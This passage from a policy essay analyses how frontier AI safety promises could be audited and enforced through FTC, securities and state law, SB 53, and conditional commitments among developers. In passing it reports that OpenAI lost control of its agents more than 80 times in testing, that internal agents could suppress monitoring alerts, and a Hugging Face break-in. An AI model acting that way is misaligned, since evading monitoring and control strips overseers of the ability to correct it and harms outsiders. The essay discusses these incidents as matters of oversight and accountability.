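The RSP would also be difficult to audit. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that the policy depends on flexibility and a "strong argument" about risk. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic wrote an argument, but has no agreed test of whether it is strong enough.

In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert non-profit, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply, rather than the companies themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. Gallagher thinks AI needs a similar separation between the companies and the people who set their standards.

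Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define best practices, and that SB 53 is stronger for not prescribing them. This is a good argument against putting detailed tests into a statute, but an expert board could revise its rules much faster than a legislature could amend a statute. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed another option. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, then license and oversee competing private bodies that would develop the methods for achieving them.

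Competition among the private bodies in that proposal could recreate Gujarat's problem: if developers could choose among them, the body with the easiest rules might attract the most customers. The government would need to check the bodies' results, as Duflo and colleagues checked the auditors' readings, and revoke the licences of those that let dangerous systems through.

AI standards will also be harder to write than accounting rules, because accountants can measure most things in money. A board could start with narrower matters, such as who can access the model weights or how quickly a company must report an incident. Outside review can help before those rules exist. For example, METR could tell that Anthropic's survey was weak evidence even without an official threshold.

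### Can an auditor keep a secret?

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. A description of how someone got past a model's safeguards could help the next attacker, and details of training or computing power could help a rival. But a source told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks. METR's team can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, for example. If a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, the team might have to rely on Anthropic to disclose it.

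A company can keep evidence private and still have it checked, because an auditor can see the evidence and publish only the conclusion. In early 2026, METR studied the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave it access to its most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell whether the missing material matters without seeing it.

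The company also has to trust the auditor's security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, and the key worked only for models that were already public. A developer can reasonably demand strong security from an auditor, but it shouldn't be the only judge of whether that security is good enough, because it could use the demand to keep out critics.

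Disclosure can also discourage companies from looking for problems. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* reports that METR has acknowledged this danger and suggested sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. That would reduce the embarrassment of finding a risk, but a company might still prefer not to know about one that would delay its product. An auditor should therefore ask which tests the company decided not to run.

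## What would make breaking a commitment costly?

An auditor who finds that a company skipped a promised test can publish that finding but can't fine the company. In the two-firm example, only an expected penalty above 25, a quarter of the market, stopped a firm from breaking its promise. American officials began trying to impose penalties on AI developers in 2026, mostly under laws much older than frontier models.

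### When a broken promise is a deceptive statement

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company said or left out something that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that mattered to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

Suppose a developer's website says that outside experts test every model before release, and the developer then releases a model without those tests. The statement is false, and a hospital that chose the model because of it has a good complaint. But if the developer changes the website before the release to say that experts test most models, the statement is true again. Section 5 therefore works best against a company that breaks a promise while still advertising it, and does much less about one that withdraws a promise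 openly, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

The FTC would also find some safety promises easier to enforce than others. A promise to protect customers' data clearly affects whether people buy the product, but it is harder to show that a promise to protect model weights from foreign spies influenced any customer, because it mostly benefits people who may never use the product. The FTC can act against an unfair practice even if the company promised nothing, but it has to show that the practice is likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

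The White House Accord may be easier to enforce than its voluntary status suggests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that because the commitments are public, the FTC could punish a signatory that breaks them. But the Accord doesn't settle who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", or whether passing an audit protects the company from legal action. A company that could be punished anyway has less reason to pay for a strict audit. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump didn't mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

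The day after the companies signed the Accord, a senior FTC official confirmed that the agency was already investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In mid-October the agency ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing matters because a deception case compares what a company told customers with what it did. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*, which cites Axios. When the inquiry became public, the agency had not said whether it had found any violations,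 according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

The FTC's chairman also helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so he is working with the companies on federal policy while his agency investigates them. Few targets of an investigation get such a chance to argue their case, though that doesn't mean he will go easy on them.

A company's first case under section 5 of the FTC Act usually ends in an order to change its conduct, without a fine, but violating that order can be very expensive. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. A similar order could impose duties on an AI developer that, unlike its own policies, it can't revise.

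### Promises to investors

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave public investors the right to sue over its statements. If a listed company misleads investors about something important and its share price falls when the truth comes out, they can try to recover their losses. They usually have to prove that the company lied or was reckless, but generally not if the false statements were in the documents that accompany a new listing.

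Securities law can apply to statements about safety. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. Safety news may matter to Anthropic's investors too, since its shares rose sharply the day it announced its delay in training.

Judges often dismiss lawsuits over general statements, such as "we take safety seriously", because no sensible investor would rely on them. Companies can also protect themselves by warning investors about risks. According to Duball, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The law therefore gives companies some reason to word their promises vaguely and describe their risks in detail.

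Securities law also protects investors, whose interests may differ from the public's. If a developer secretly skips a safety test, beats its rivals to market and doubles its profits, its investors have lost nothing. They have a case only if someone finds out and the share price falls.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have moved faster than the FTC. Florida brought the first state suit against OpenAI in June 2026, accusing the company of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Consumer law suits these cases because the people who heard the assurances are also the people the product may have harmed.

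California's suit bears more closely on the promises that frontier developers make to governments. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta also calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

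OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major developer has found. It said it had strengthened its safeguards since the break-in and published detailed reports on what happened. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. He also alleges that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered the community. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise or a customer, so it could cover harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

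The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If the judge counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. OpenAI could lose more if the court grants the state's other requests, which are to order changes to its practices and take any profits it made from the alleged misconduct.

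### Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53 targets broken safety promises more directly by requiring large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks. A developer is large under the law if its yearly revenue is above $500 million and it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its framework must explain how it deals with catastrophic risks. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the law's threshold for these risks as death or serious injury to at least 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

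Every three months, the company must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. It can't make materially false statements about whether it is following its framework. Only the attorney general can sue over these duties, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), although employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

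New York and Illinois have passed related laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union uses a similar method. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign and follow it to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework and carry it out. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties and has to show in some other way that it meets them.

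The largest fines vary widely. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, and the last column of the table uses that figure.

| Law | Largest fine | Time Anthropic would need to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 11 minutes, then 34 minutes |
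| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

Suppose a company with $47 billion in revenue could gain $1 billion by skipping a two-month test. Under SB 53, it would come out ahead unless the state proved 1,000 separate violations. The largest European fine would be $1.41 billion, but the company would still expect to profit if it put the chance of having to pay below 71 percent, so even the European fine needs good monitoring to be a deterrent.

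The size of SB 53's fines may matter less than who gets to interpret a developer's framework. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it decided for itself that its ambiguous rule didn't require certain safeguards. Under SB 53, California can ask a judge to decide what a developer's rule means. The judge would probably rule long after a model's release, but the decision would affect how the company could read the same rule next time.

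California has so far brought its biggest case under older laws, perhaps partly because of how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported that the Hugging Face attack physically hurt anyone. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, so some of OpenAI's other incidents might fit the definition better.

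*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. It notes that California still has to make important choices about how to carry out the law, including how detailed the frameworks should be. The level of detail will largely determine how much courts can enforce under the law, because a judge can't hold a company to a safeguard that its framework doesn't mention.

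### Do penalties make companies promise less?

A company that has to obey whatever it publishes can protect itself by publishing less. Anthropic seems to have done this with its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it chose to satisfy SB 53. Gallagher argues that this left Anthropic with a detailed policy that isn't legally binding and a vague one that is. She expects that if the developer with the best reputation for safety uses the law to minimise its commitments, the others will too.

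Anthropic says the compliance framework covers what the law requires, while the RSP remains a voluntary statement of what the company considers best practice, even where that goes further than the law. This explanation is reasonable, because companies would publish fewer ambitious ideas if publishing them created a legal duty. But the separation also means that California can't enforce the promises that made Anthropic's reputation.

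SB 53 probably made no difference to Anthropic's pause promise. Even if the RSP had been the company's legal framework, the law would have let Anthropic rewrite it.

A large enough penalty for breaking promises can discourage firms from making them. In the two-firm example, suppose a detailed promise is worth 10 to a firm because customers and recruits like it. The firm means to keep the promise, but there is a 20 percent chance that it will break it by accident, perhaps because the safeguards take longer than planned. An expected penalty above 25 is enough to deter a deliberate breach. If an accidental breach carries the same penalty, a firm that makes the promise loses a fifth of that penalty on average, so it will still make the promise as long as the penalty is below 50. A penalty between 25 and 50 therefore deters deliberate breaches without discouraging the promise.

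If the chance of an accidental breach is 50 percent, the firm will stop making the promise once the penalty reaches 20. At that level of risk, any penalty large enough to deter cheating would also discourage the promise. Regulators can avoid this by punishing accidents less than deliberate breaches. SB 53 already does some of this. Its fines depend on how serious the violation is, and it excuses a mistaken statement about compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

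Smaller fines are unlikely to persuade companies to put more detail in their legal frameworks, which weakens the argument against heavy penalties. Anthropic wrote a thin compliance framework even though it could earn back the law's largest fine in minutes. A better solution is for the law to specify what a framework must contain, such as the test results that would stop a release. A company could then avoid the penalty only by following its framework or staying out of the business.

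Penalties may discourage companies from being honest about their failures. Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. The company had reported in October that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and it gave his office the figure of 80 incidents. A rival reading the complaint might decide to look less hard for such incidents. American aviation regulators dealt with a similar problem by generally waiving fines for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. A state could do the same for AI incidents and save its heaviest fines for companies that hide them.

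### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer takes less risk in promising an expensive precaution if the promise is conditional on other developers taking it too. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' safety practices, recommends such conditional commitments for precautions that would be worthwhile if every frontier developer took them, but costly and ineffective if only one did. Each developer would also explain how the others could assure it that they will act.

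In the two-firm example, a firm that kept its promise while its rival broke it got only 15. A firm with a conditional promise could speed up as soon as it saw the breach, and would then get 40. It no longer has to fear being the only one that holds back for long. Its rival can still gain by cheating in secret, so the promise needs a trigger that somebody can check. One might read:

> Until 1 July 2027, the company will not train a model with more than ten times the computing power of its largest current model. This promise takes effect if Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all published it by 1 February. An evaluator accepted by all five will inspect their computing records every month. If the evaluator reports a breach, the other four are free to resume after 14 days.

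Because the clause requires all five signatures, any one company can stop it from taking effect. The Paris climate agreement avoided this problem by taking effect once 55 countries with 55 percent of global emissions had joined. AI developers could similarly require four signatures out of five, but the four would then have to accept one unrestrained rival. Anthropic makes a weaker conditional commitment in its current policy. It promises a delay if all its closest competitors can show that they have contained the risk, but the policy includes no way to find out whether they have.

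Antitrust law may be a bigger obstacle. It bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new products can look like a cartel. In 1978 an association of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that the ban protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument, holding that competitors can't defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

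Competition authorities have good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI developers that met to discuss safety could likewise agree on tests they all find easy. But antitrust cases can also threaten useful agreements, as happened with the Brazilian soy traders' agreement.

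Developers can lower the legal risk by agreeing on tests and security standards instead of release dates, or by asking the Justice Department for its view before they sign. Each developer could also publish its own conditional promise without negotiating with the others, though officials might treat even that as an invitation to collude. If they did, the FTC could pursue a company for making a promise as well as for breaking one. The safest option would be a law that lets developers coordinate their pace under government supervision.

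Dario Amodei called for coordination of this kind in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. But Altman specifically pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, which OpenAI could do without agreeing to any limit on speed.

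Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat. Trump had called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX", ABC News reports. At the White House later that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If Huang is right, nobody needs to coordinate a slowdown. Amodei's proposal rests on the assumption that they conflict at least sometimes, and the Accord that both men's companies signed did not settle the question.

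### Making promises harder to rewrite

If a company can change a commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient, it never has to break it. SB 53 requires developers to update their frameworks every year and report major changes within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. They also have to publish their reasons. But the 30 days start after the change, so on a literal reading, a developer could drop a test on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish its reasons on 30 March.

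Advance notice would be more useful. If Anthropic had promised 180 days' notice before weakening its policy, the version it announced on 24 February 2026 would have taken effect on 23 August. The pause promise would have applied until then, and legislators who had relied on it would have had six months to respond. Holden Karnofsky spent a year getting the change through the company, so a notice period that overlapped with this work might have added little delay.

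Only changes that weaken a policy need advance notice, since a company should be able to add a safeguard immediately. But many revisions weaken some parts of a policy and strengthen others, and a company classifying its own changes would be tempted to call them improvements, so an outside evaluator could classify them. The evaluator could also approve an urgent change without notice if new evidence showed that the old rule was making a model more dangerous.

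Requiring outside consent would be stronger still, provided that the outsider has some reason to refuse. A committee appointed by the chief executive probably wouldn't have one, but an attorney general might. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it made several commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit that deal, claiming that evidence from a trial between Musk and Altman showed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The coalition may be wrong about the evidence, but it could take its complaint to an official with power over the company, whereas nobody outside Anthropic had comparable power over its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

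### The threat of a law

A company will do more voluntarily to avoid a law when the law seems more likely. Suppose a law would cost a developer 40 and the developer thinks it has a 50 percent chance of passing. The developer would be willing to spend up to 20 on voluntary measures that prevent it. If the chance falls to 10 percent, it would spend no more than 4.

Federal legislation currently looks unlikely. Duball reports that Trump opposes it and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House report on AI.

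The threat from the states is more credible. On 18 November California published recommendations for further laws, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had said in February that requirements for outside audits could return under California's next governor. The current governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier Wiener bill that included them, and Wiener left them out of SB 53.

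Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could remove much of this threat. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at establishing a single national AI policy. *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53. Also in December, Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed a separate Federal Communications Commission inquiry into overriding state AI laws, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, but Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification to replace them.

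An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court. Even an unsuccessful challenge may lead companies to expect weaker enforcement while the case continues. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, a developer could break its framework without violating any American law written to enforce it.

Pre-emption wouldn't weaken promises if the federal law were at least as strong as the state laws it replaced. Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard, and when Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. A strong federal law would also still apply to developers that moved to another state.

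A threat works best if companies know what would trigger it. California's legislators could announce, for example, that they will introduce an audit bill if any signatory of the White House Accord fails to name an auditor by its 31 December deadline. But a company might then hire the cheapest auditor it could find just before the deadline. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that close monitoring works better than explicit threats, so California would probably achieve more by inspecting the auditors' work every year.
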